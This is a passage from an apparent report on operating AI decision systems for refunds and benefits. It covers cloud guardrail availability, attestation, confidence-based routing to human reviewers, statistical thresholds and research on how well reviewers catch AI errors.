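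The auditor would need all of these details to repeat the original run exactly. On a managed cloud service, the deployer normally knows the model's name and its own settings, but not which chip handled a request or how many other requests were in the batch. A deployer that runs its own machines can record these details and keep the old version, but it still needs access to the same type of chip. That requirement favours NVIDIA GPUs, which many companies sell and rent out, over TPUs and Trainium, which customers mostly use through Google's and Amazon's clouds. A deployer that chooses TPUs or Trainium to save money may therefore find it harder to repeat its decisions elsewhere.

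An auditor can learn more by running the case many times. If 98 of 100 runs refuse the refund, the refusal was typical of the system. If 55 refuse and 45 approve, the woman's result was close to a coin toss, and the airline has a problem even if it can never recreate the original run.

Fixed rules don't have this difficulty. A gateway that blocks refunds above $200 will block a $350 refund on any chip. A solver will also reach the same verdict from the same rules and translated facts, as long as it has time to finish. However, the language models might translate the conversation differently on a second attempt. The log should therefore keep the original draft, scores and translated facts, so that the auditor can at least repeat the steps that follow from them.

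### Four places to run the system

| | Public cloud | Government cloud region | Disconnected installation | Deployer's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | The widest choice | Those the provider offers and has had approved there | A separate list for the installation | Mostly models with public weights |
| Guardrails | The provider's full range, but not in every region | Part of the range | What the provider includes or the deployer installs | Toolkits and guard models with public weights |
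| Who can see the data | The deployer, and the provider as far as its controls allow | The same, inside a restricted boundary | The operator and anyone who services the machines | The deployer |
| Updates | The provider installs them | The provider installs them, after any approval they need | Someone has to bring them in | The deployer decides |

Amazon runs two GovCloud regions for US government customers and others with strict requirements. Models and features need separate approval there under FedRAMP, the federal programme for authorising cloud services, and under the Defense Department's impact levels, which rise with data sensitivity. Bedrock's guardrails received approval for FedRAMP High and impact levels 4 and 5 in May 2025, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock models get FedRAMP High and DoD IL-4/5 approval* (2025).

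An approved model may not work with the usual guardrails. AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) announced the same approvals for those models on June 25, 2026. The models run on Mantle, a newer Amazon system for serving models. According to AWS's *Supported Regions and models for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, requests sent through Mantle's own interface cannot use Bedrock's guardrails, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 don't support them at all.

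A request to either of these two models returns an error if it names a guardrail. Deleting the guardrail from the request clears the error but leaves the text unchecked. The safe fix is to send the text to the guardrail in a separate call, which works with any model. The agency's own code must then make that call before and after every reply, and withhold the reply if the call fails.

Some AWS guardrails are not available in GovCloud. AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* lists both tiers of content filters as available in 25 regions, including GovCloud's western region. The newer Standard tier of the groundedness check is available in only 11 regions, none of them in GovCloud. A benefits office using GovCloud that wants to check answers against its documents would have to use the older tier, which interprets text literally, or install its own check. When Amazon introduced its detect-only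 interface for agents in June 2026, AWS listed it in seven regions, none of them in GovCloud.

### Where Automated Reasoning checks are available

Amazon's logical check is offered in even fewer places. The most recent addition came on June 16, 2026, with AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). That makes seven regions:

- Northern Virginia, Ohio and Oregon in the United States
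- Frankfurt, Ireland and Paris in Europe
- Sydney in Australia

Amazon's pages are inconsistent about this list. Copies of AWS's guide to the checks still give six regions, without Sydney. The inconsistency matters more for GovCloud. AWS's *Customer managed KMS keys now available for Automated Reasoning checks* (2025), published that October, includes GovCloud among the regions. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025), published a month later, omits it, as do the guide and the Sydney announcement. The checks are probably not available in GovCloud, but an agency should confirm this in its own account before designing a service around them.

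An agency could keep its application in GovCloud and call a service in one of Amazon's standard regions. AWS describes this arrangement for models and recommends the simplest version, which connects over the internet, for pilot projects. If the agency used the same route for the logical check, the claimant's question and the draft answer would leave GovCloud, which may defeat the purpose of hosting the application there.

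A large organisation can centrally impose a guardrail on all its AWS accounts, including those in GovCloud, but AWS excludes Automated Reasoning checks from this feature. Each team has to add those checks itself.

### Disconnected installations and access to data

A disconnected or air-gapped installation has no link to the public cloud. Google offers its Gemini models this way, and Singapore's government technology agency is among the early users, according to SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers*. Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped* reports provisional authorisations at impact level 6, which covers classified information up to secret. The installation has its own catalogue of models, which may not include the one a deployer tested in the public cloud. Google also offers a connected version, which runs Gemini on Google-managed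 hardware on the customer's local network.

Microsoft (2026) announced in February that customers can run Azure's infrastructure without a cloud connection and bring large AI models into these disconnected environments. Channel Dive notes that the large models are for "qualified customers".

A system with no outside connection gets updates only when someone carries them in. This helps an auditor, because the filter that ran in March is still there in June, but that filter has not been updated for attacks invented since March. Automatic updates in the public cloud keep the filter more current, but make it harder to audit because it keeps changing.

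A provider may process data outside the region where it is hosted. AWS says it can send guardrail checks to other regions in the same geography to spread the load. When a deployer builds or tests rules for the logical check from a US or EU region, the work may move to another region within the US or the EU respectively. AWS may also take some metadata about customised models out of GovCloud when a customer asks it to investigate a fault.

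Deployers can also hold their own encryption keys for the policies and tests they store for Automated Reasoning checks. This gives them control over the stored text, but the service still has to decrypt a policy to use it. AWS claims "zero operator access" for Mantle, meaning that its staff cannot access what customers send during processing. An agency with only AWS's word for this may want a way to verify it.

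### What hardware attestation proves

Confidential computing is meant to supply such evidence. The processor keeps a program and its data in a protected area of memory and encrypts whatever leaves it, so the cloud provider's staff and other software on the machine cannot read them. Some GPUs extend this protection to the model's calculations.

Attestation lets the customer check that the protection is on before sending any data:

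1. As the machine starts the software, the hardware calculates a fingerprint of it, called a hash, which changes if even one character of the code changes.
2. The hardware signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
3. The customer's software checks the signature and compares the hash with the one it expects.
4. If they match, it sends the data, encrypted so that only the protected program can read it.

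For the airline, this can prove that a genuine chip loaded a particular version of the software. If the hash also covers the model file and the guardrail's settings, it proves which versions of those were loaded, but if it covers only the model, the airline has no proof that the guardrail was there. The protected program also has to sign the reply to the woman with a key that exists only inside the protected area, to show that the reply came from that software.

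Attestation does not show that the reply is correct. If the airline loads an outdated policy page, attestation confirms only that this is the page it loaded. Anthropic's miscalculating software would also have passed, because it was the version Anthropic had meant to install. An auditor can learn little from a matching hash about what a program does unless somebody has examined the code, and most providers keep their code secret. The customer also still has to trust the chip's manufacturer, since a hardware flaw or a stolen key would undermine every signature.

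The main slowdown comes from encrypting data as it moves between the CPU and the chip that runs the model. It matters more when more data moves for each calculation. In COGNIT-Guard, copying a message to the NPU took 0.82 ms. If encryption tripled that, a doubtful message would take about 91 ms instead of 89. Loading a 140 GB model through the same encrypted connection could take noticeably longer, but a server does this once and then answers many requests. A deployer can measure the slowdown by sending the same thousand requests with the protection on and off, then comparing the slowest replies as well as the average.

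## Deciding which cases a person reviews

After the automated checks, the airline still has answers that none of them approved, including most of those sent through Amazon's logical check, and its clerks can't read them all. The usual solution is routing, in which software gives each case a confidence score, lets the AI settle those above a threshold, and sends the rest to staff. The score can be a confidence estimate the model generates when prompted, the probability it assigned to the words in its answer, or the output of a separate program trained to predict errors.

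Some decisions need two thresholds. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) describes a system that accepts cases scoring above an upper threshold, rejects those below a lower one and sends the cases in between to people. An airline could automatically pay refund claims that are almost certainly valid, refuse those that almost certainly aren't and have a clerk review the rest. It could also remove the lower threshold, so that only a clerk can refuse a claim.

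### Error against coverage

A useful confidence score ranks most of the AI's errors near the bottom. The table sorts 1,000 invented cases, 50 of which the AI got wrong, into groups from most to least confident. For each group, the last two columns show the results if the AI decides the cases in that group and every group above it without human review.

| Cases | Wrong | Error rate in the group | Coverage | Error rate among settled cases |
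|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 most confident | 2 | 0.4% | 50% | 0.4% |
| Next 200 | 4 | 2% | 70% | 0.9% |
| Next 150 | 9 | 6% | 85% | 1.8% |
| Next 100 | 15 | 15% | 95% | 3.2% |
| 50 least confident | 20 | 40% | 100% | 5% |

Plotting the last column against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve, which *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) uses to describe such a system's performance. Here the curve stays under 1% up to 70% coverage, then climbs to the AI's overall error rate of 5% at full coverage. If the score were useless, the curve would be flat at 5%. If the score were perfect, the curve would stay at zero up to 95% coverage, because all 50 errors would be in the last 5% of cases.

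A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 94% of the answers it gives with 94% confidence are right. A model could overstate its confidence in every case and still rank the cases correctly, and the deployer could then find a good threshold by checking labelled cases. The deployer would be misled only by taking the confidence scores at face value, for instance by setting the threshold at 99% in the belief that at most 1% of the cases the model settles will be wrong.

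### How far to trust a model's confidence

Language models tend to be overconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, which stated 88% confidence on average but got 79% of the questions right. They were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. On the hardest version of a task that involved predicting a person's age at death, the models stated 34.2% confidence when the true chance was 9.6%. The airline's unusual cases may therefore be the ones where confidence is least reliable. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) found that the gap can be much wider, with open-weight models averaging 74% to 97% confidence on tasks where their error rates ran from 3% to 80%.

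Newer models vary a great deal. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 four-choice questions and calculated a Brier score for each, which is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. A calibrated model's expected score is at most 0.25, so Flash-Lite's confidence must be badly off. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random with 25% stated confidence. This is weaker evidence of poor calibration, because a calibrated model that is right half the time and states 50% confidence would score 0.25.

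Even very inaccurate probabilities can rank cases usefully. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose open mathematical conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. On the 87 that turned out to be suitable, its average estimate was 61.7%, but it resolved only nine (10.3%). Still, it resolved 4 of the 17 conjectures it had rated at 75% or more, compared with 5 of the other 70. With only nine successes, some of which shared a method of proof, the ranking may be better or worse than it looks.

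Differences in ranking probably also explain why similarly accurate systems can require very different amounts of review. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) of Scale AI tested 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audits. Without human review, GPT-5.4 got 72.8% right and Claude Sonnet 5 got 72.5%. Reaching a target of 76% required people to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and 29.6% of Sonnet 5's.

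A deployer can train a better score for choosing which cases a person reviews. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that predicts a content-moderation model's errors from several signals, including the probabilities of its words and its stated confidence. On a set of English texts, publishing all of gpt-4o-mini's decisions without review cost an estimated $127 in errors. Using the raw probabilities to choose cases for review raised the estimated cost to between $132 and $138, while using the trained predictor lowered it to $38. On a set of videos the savings were smaller, and for some models there were none. The estimates treat human reviewers as always right, and most of the researchers work for a vendor, Zefr.

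*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' internal calculations contain a well-calibrated estimate of their accuracy, which their stated confidence barely reflects. Customers of closed models can't read this estimate because they don't have access to the models' internals.

Models differ widely in how cautious they are when they decide for themselves whether to ask for help. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, told eight models how accurate a prediction was likely to be and had them choose between acting on it and handing the case over. GPT-5-mini tended to act once the likely accuracy reached about 53%, and GPT-5-nano only at about 91%. Telling GPT-5-mini that an error costs four times as much as a review, and giving it more time to reason, raised its share of correct choices from 64.7% to 87.1%. It still chose wrongly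 about one time in eight, whereas a threshold in ordinary software applies the deployer's rule every time.

### What one review is worth

The right threshold depends on the benefit and cost of a review. Let p be the AI's error rate in the cases under review, d the reviewer's catch rate, f the wrong-override rate, C the cost of an error and c the cost of a review.

The AI is wrong with probability p, and the reviewer then corrects it with probability d, which saves p·d·C on average. The AI is right with probability 1 − p, and the reviewer then replaces its output with a wrong one with probability f, which loses (1 − p)·f·C. The review itself costs c either way. Its value is therefore

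p·d·C − (1 − p)·f·C − c

Suppose, for illustration, that reviewers catch 60% of errors and spoil 1% of correct outputs, an error costs $500, and a review costs $8. In the agent experiments described earlier, people stopped between 14% and 60% of the actions they should have.

| | p = 5% | p = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Errors removed, as a share of cases | 3.00% | 0.60% |
| Errors added, as a share of cases | 0.95% | 0.99% |
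| Saved per case | $15.00 | $3.00 |
| Lost per case to wrong overrides | $4.75 | $4.95 |
| Cost of the review | $8.00 | $8.00 |
| Value of the review | +$2.25 | −$9.95 |
| Review cost per error caught | $267 | $1,333 |

Review breaks even when p is about 4.3%. With these values of d and f, reviewers add more errors than they remove whenever p is below 1.6%, so review loses money however much an error costs. At a p of 1%, for example, each review would lose $203 if an error cost $50,000 instead of $500.

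This conclusion depends on f. If reviewers never spoiled a correct output, review at p = 1% would pay for itself once an error cost more than $1,333. People may override a system less often when they know it is nearly always right, so f could fall with p. But d may fall as well, because reviewers become less vigilant when errors are rare. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI becomes more accurate, which would raise c.

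*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a theoretical paper, also finds that beyond some level of capability, the AI alone does better than a person it assists. In its model, this happens because people treat the AI's advice as independent of what they already know, even when both rest on the same information.

The threshold for review should depend on how much an error would cost in each case. With the same reviewers, a case where an error would cost $50 is worth reviewing only if the AI's chance of being wrong is above 28%. If an error would cost $5,000, that threshold falls to 1.9%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju give a simpler rule, which is to send a case to a person when the AI's confidence is below 1 − c/C, where c is the cost of a review and C is the cost of an error. For a $500 error, this means reviewing cases below 98.4% confidence, but the rule assumes that the reviewer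 is always right. With the fallible reviewers in the example, the confidence threshold drops to 95.7%.

### Review by group instead of all or nothing

Because p is the error rate in the cases under review, routing can make review worthwhile even when the AI's overall error rate is low. In the table of 1,000 cases, reviewing everything gains $2,250. Reviewing only the 300 lowest-confidence cases gains $9,520, because each review in the two highest-confidence groups loses money.

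Suppose a better model makes 10 errors instead of 50, spread over the five groups in the same proportions. Only the 50 least confident cases, where 8% are wrong, are still worth reviewing, down from 300, and the total gain is $570. If the 10 errors were spread evenly over all the cases, every group's error rate would be below 4.3% and every review would lose money. The amount of review a very accurate AI still needs therefore depends largely on whether its few errors are concentrated in the cases with low confidence scores.

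In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*) found that the best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the uncertain ones. Showing people the AI's prediction as well added negligible benefit, and it may even do harm in the cases sent to them. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the AI was right on only 46 of 122 low-confidence questions, and when it was wrong, people who saw its output adopted its answer more than half the time. The airline would probably lose little by letting a clerk decide a doubtful claim before she sees the AI's draft.

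Pointing reviewers to a specific problem might help more. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated reviews for SNAP, the US food assistance programme. In one version, a statistical model picked risky cases and staff searched them for mistakes. In another, an AI also flagged discrepancies, such as wages that didn't match a pay stub. The first version cost about seven times as much as the second. However, the simulation assumed that a reviewer corrects 80% of the real errors the AI flags, in five minutes each, but has a 50% chance of success when searching part of a case for ten minutes. Nobody has yet shown that an AI can flag SNAP errors that well, and it couldn't flag income that the applicant never mentioned.

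### Thresholds with a guarantee

A deployer that can't put a price on errors can limit them instead through selective prediction, which *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes in two versions. In the first, the deployer sets an acceptable error rate and automates as many cases as that rate allows. In the second, it sets the number of cases to automate and minimises the errors among them, which suits an office whose staff can read only 200 cases a day.

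The method in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* guarantees, with a probability the deployer chooses, that the error rate among the settled cases stays below the target. It needs many labelled cases drawn at random from the same population as the future ones. In the table, the most confident half contains 2 errors in 500, but the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 1.3%. Even for that half, the deployer couldn't promise a rate below 1% with 95% confidence.

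Conformal risk control gives a weaker guarantee that is easier to meet. The deployer defines a loss for each case, which must have an upper limit and must not increase as the threshold becomes stricter. For routing, the loss can be 1 if the AI settles the case wrongly and 0 otherwise. The deployer then picks the most lenient threshold at which

(labelled cases settled wrongly + 1) ÷ (labelled cases + 1) ≤ target

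With 1,000 labelled cases and a target of 1%, the AI may settle up to 9 of them wrongly. In the table, it could settle 70% of the cases, which results in 6 errors, but not 85%, which results in 15. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves that the expected loss on the next case is then no higher than the target. The proof requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that the next case is no more likely to be unusual than any of the labelled ones.

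According to the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), this guarantee holds on average across the sets of labelled cases the deployer might have drawn, so a deployer with an unlucky set can exceed the target. The loss also counts wrong decisions as a share of all cases, including those that staff handle, much as Amazon's soundness figure does. The error rate among settled cases alone doesn't fit the original theorem, because a stricter threshold can raise it by removing correct answers. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the theory to such measures.

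Learning to defer also takes the reviewer's abilities into account. A clerk may be poor at fare rules but good at judging hardship, so it may be better to send her a hardship case about which the AI is fairly confident than a fare question about which it is not. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) describes the ideal router as one that sends each case to whoever has the lowest expected loss, including the fee for consulting them. Training such a router directly is impractical, so researchers use a substitute objective. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) proved that one such objective is consistent, meaning that a router with a score close enough to the best possible on it also makes close to the best possible decisions. The proof does not guarantee any particular error rate after training on a limited number of cases. Training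 also requires records of how people decided the same kinds of cases.

If the AI's error rate is μ and the target error rate for the cases it settles is α, Kotte shows that people must review at least (μ − α) ÷ (1 − α) of all cases, whatever method selects them. For an AI that is wrong 5% of the time and a target of 1%, that is about 4%. With the score in the table, people would need to review nearly 30%, because the score ranks cases imperfectly.

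### What the formula leaves out

An AI's error rate can be low on average but high for one group. Suppose the AI is wrong in 1% of all cases, but in 20% of the 2% that come from people who write in a minority language. Reviewing every case would lose $9.95 a case, while reviewing only this group's cases would gain $48 a case. A confidence threshold won't pick out these cases if the model is just as confident about them as about the rest. The deployer can set a separate threshold for each group, but this may send many more cases to staff. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), separate thresholds for each subject and level of difficulty cut the share of cases the model settled from 85% to 48%.

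The formula also treats every error as a separate event. If a wrong setting makes the AI reject every claim that comes with a foreign death certificate, a clerk who notices and reports one such rejection can prevent hundreds more, so her report is worth far more than $500.

Another problem is that p changes with the caseload. After a storm, the airline might receive thousands of claims that look nothing like last month's. All the guarantees above assume that the caseload doesn't change in this way. When Kotte applied thresholds set on one dataset to another where the model's error rate was above the target, the thresholds failed to keep errors within the target in 14 of 16 cases. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* reports that after a shift toward harder cases, a single overall threshold exceeded its limit in 31% to 39% of trials, while the group thresholds stayed at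 or near the limit. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) suggests monitoring recent cases and recalculating the threshold once they have drifted too far.

Total harm can rise even if the error rate falls, because the number of cases can grow. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of an agency whose applications triple because applicants use AI, while better screening halves its error rate. The agency then makes 50% more harmful approvals than before.

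The formula counts corrected errors as the only benefit of a review, but people may have a right to be heard whether or not the decision changes. The woman who rang the airline before her flight and got no answer may want someone to consider her attempt to call and give her a reason, even if the refusal stands. Where regulators require human involvement because a use is risky, an agency must provide it even if it loses $9.95 a case.

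The formula also requires a value for p, which comes from reviews. Once routing is in place, staff see only the doubtful cases, whose error rate is a poor guide to the error rate of the rest. A deployer that stops reviewing confident cases because they are 99.5% correct will not find out when their accuracy falls.

### Auditing the cases nobody reviewed

The remedy is to check a random sample of the cases the AI settled. SNAP already does this for decisions made by people. Chohlas-Wood describes how each state draws a random sample of households every month, and auditors re-examine the files, interview the participants again and collect new information. The federal government uses the results to estimate each state's payment error rate. From October 2027, states with a rate of 6% or more will have to pay part of the cost of benefits.

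The number of audits depends on the error rate the deployer expects and the precision it wants. To estimate p to within a margin e with 95% confidence, it needs about

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ e²

For p = 1% and a margin of half a percentage point, n = 3.8416 × 0.0099 ÷ 0.000025, or about 1,522 cases. The total caseload hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. A portal that settles a million cases a year would audit about 0.15% of them, but an office that settles 3,000 would have to audit about a third. If the AI improved until p was 0.1%, a deployer that kept the margin at half of p would need roughly ten times as many audits.

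The auditors also have to be much more reliable than ordinary reviewers. With p at 1%, an auditor who caught 60% of errors and wrongly rejected 1% of correct outputs would report an error rate of 1.59%, and most of the errors she reported would be her own mistakes. This is a good reason for SNAP's second interviews and for having two people independently confirm each error.

A sample of 1,522 would contain only about 30 cases from the minority-language group. That is probably enough to notice an error rate of 20%, but not to tell 3% from 1%. The deployer can audit a larger share of small groups and then weight the results so that each group counts in proportion to its real size.

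## What human reviewers catch and miss

Many governments allow agencies to use algorithms in serious decisions only with human oversight. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policy documents that prescribe or recommend such oversight. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, 14 require that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

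Green finds two flaws in these policies. First, most research suggests people can't do the job. They are bad at telling good algorithmic advice from bad, so they follow wrong advice and override right advice. Second, the policies make poor systems acceptable, because an agency can point critics to the human reviewer and blame that reviewer when something goes wrong. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although by his own account the system was wrong 96% of the time.

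Green also objects to the reasoning behind some of the policies. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score in sentencing, and upheld one sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. But a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences. Similarly, if an agency trusts an algorithm only because staff will often override it, Green thinks the agency should improve the algorithm or stop using it.

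Green proposes that an agency justify an algorithm before asking anyone to supervise it. The agency would explain in writing why the decision suits an algorithm and why this algorithm is trustworthy. It would also have to show that people can oversee the algorithm, through experiments with laypeople and then with the staff who will use it. The public or an elected body would then review the report, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. Where a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has proved reliable, Green would leave most of the work to the algorithm, since too much human involvement could make the decisions worse.

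If the AI is accurate, real cases will contain too few errors for these experiments, so the agency would have to plant some. Tests of groundedness checks have the same shortage of errors.

### People and AI compared with either alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.8 is a large one.

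On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is also how most review works.

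One experiment in the collection used the same set-up for different tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time in each of the two tasks below.

| | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors to raise accuracy from 73% to 90% on the bird task. On the hotel reviews, they must have changed at least 5.5% of its correct answers to wrong ones, and more if they also corrected any errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to distrust the AI.

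These experiments mostly used older kinds of AI, so the average loss may not apply to newer systems. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall gain or loss. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) found the loss again in *AutoAnalysis*, which covered only generative AI. They had AI agents find the papers and extract 1,955 results from 420 of them. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. The agents may also have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

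Both analyses measure average performance, so they can't show whether people missed the AI's errors or overrode its correct answers. An experiment has to report these two kinds of mistake separately to show that.

### How many errors reviewers correct

Automation bias is one reason reviewers miss errors. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, who studied public-sector decisions, define it as overreliance on algorithmic advice "even in the face of 'warning signals' from other sources". They also discuss "selective adherence", in which officials follow the advice in some cases but not in others. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) adopt their definition of automation bias in *Rethinking the Loop*, a report on public benefits for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy organisation.

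*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested rating on the standard scale for breast scans, and the radiologists believed a new AI product had produced these ratings. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

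Inexperienced radiologists gave correct ratings 79.7% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did so 82.3% and 45.5% of the time. The share of correct ratings after a wrong suggestion is the catch rate. The share of wrong ratings after a right suggestion is the wrong-override rate, because in those cases the radiologist changed the suggestion for the worse.

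In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had altered. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online crowdworkers used AI labels, which were sometimes wrong, to make decisions about tutoring.

| Reviewers | Catch rate | Wrong-override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 19.8% | 20.3% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | 24.8% | 18.7% |
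| Very experienced radiologists | 45.5% | 17.7% |
| Experts on teaching videos | 44% | 10% |
| Tutors | 34% | – |
| Crowdworkers | 24.5% | – |

The video experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. These figures count ratings they doubted rather than ratings they changed.

On the 40 mammograms, the supposed AI was right 70% of the time. By these figures, inexperienced radiologists would have lowered its accuracy to about 62%, and very experienced ones would have raised it to 71%. The experiment exaggerates the problem in some ways, since no hospital would knowingly use an AI that is wrong in 30% of cases, and some of the changes may have been between neighbouring ratings. Still, most of the radiologists missed most of the errors, even though they were working in their own field.

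Noticing an error is also easier than correcting it. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people accepted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Of those who rejected a wrong suggestion, only 28.9% found the right answer. An office that counts every rejection as a success will therefore overestimate how well its reviewers perform.

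Wrong AI advice can be worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis study in which 223 health professionals were less accurate than usual when the AI was wrong. Experience may offer some protection against wrong advice, but it also reduces the benefit of AI help. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a language model's list of possible diagnoses helped doctors with less experience but not specialists.

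### Reviewers who override too much

People also reject good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 randomised trial in which 50 doctors worked through up to six written cases in an hour. Those who could use a language model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those who could not, and the difference may be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

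Field evidence from several US jurisdictions shows the same problem. According to Green, judges there often override an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, which raises the number of people in detention. They also tend to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. These overrides are harder to classify as errors than a misread mammogram, because a judge may weigh things the score leaves out. But treating Black and white defendants with the same score differently is hard to defend as error correction.

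In the earlier example of the value of review, reviewers caught 60% of errors and spoiled 1% of correct outputs, and review broke even when the AI was wrong in about 4.3% of cases. With the same costs and the tutors' catch rate of 34%, the break-even point rises to 7.4%. The rate at which reviewers spoil correct outputs matters more. If the video experts had acted on all their doubts, and every correction had been right, the break-even point would be 21%. With the rates of the very experienced radiologists, it would be 31%. Few deployers would use an AI that is wrong that often. Office reviewers probably spoil far fewer correct outputs than people in an experiment who expect to find errors, but a deployer should measure this rate before assuming it is 1%.

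### Does the catch rate fall when the AI errs less often?

The best evidence on what reviewers miss comes from people who search images for something rare. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of images or fewer. It also cites miss rates of up to 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners at work, though rarity is unlikely to be the only cause.

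*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* tested the effect of rarity on working radiologists. The researchers added extra cases to the workload of a practice with 14 radiologists, which raised the share of cancers from about 0.3% to 1%. None of the radiologists reported noticing an added case. Six of them also took part in a laboratory session in which cancers were common, and they missed more cancers in the practice, where cancers were rare. The study is close to the test one would want, although the clinic differs from a laboratory in other ways, such as interruptions.

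*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which people found a smaller share of targets, and raised fewer false alarms, when 2% of images contained a target than when half did. They had become less willing to report anything. If reviewers of AI output behave the same way, they will catch a smaller share of a better AI's errors, but they will also wrongly override it less often, and wrong overrides will do less harm.

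Rarity doesn't always increase misses. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, it did not do so in a search for lesions, even among novices. The researchers suggest that their task may have been too easy, since people made few errors.

Experiments with AI advice are more relevant to checking a refund letter than studies of people scanning X-rays, but there are fewer of them. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* starts with a mathematical model in which people have less reason to make an effort as the AI improves, so a better AI can lead to worse joint results. He then hired 181 recruiters to review 44 résumés and, according to Collins (2024) in *Human-AI collaboration*, judge the applicants' mathematical ability. Big Think reports that recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé, followed its recommendations blindly and did worse than those with the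 weaker AI.

That result is possible only if the weaker AI leaves reviewers a lot to correct. Suppose one AI is wrong in 25% of cases and reviewers catch 60% of its errors, so 10% of cases stay wrong. If a better AI is wrong in 15% of cases, the joint result gets worse when reviewers catch less than a third of its errors. But if the AI improves from 5% wrong to 1%, at most 1% of cases stay wrong, ignoring any correct answers that reviewers override. The joint result could then get worse only if reviewers used to catch more than 80% of errors, which is far above the rates in the table. For a highly accurate AI, the danger is that people rely on review even though it adds little.

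In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports that people in his own research came to rely more on systems that gave them direct answers, and afterwards had trouble detecting even obvious errors. Testers in Anthropic's coding study, described earlier, were also less likely to refuse a dangerous command late in a session than early on, though tiredness could explain part of that drop.

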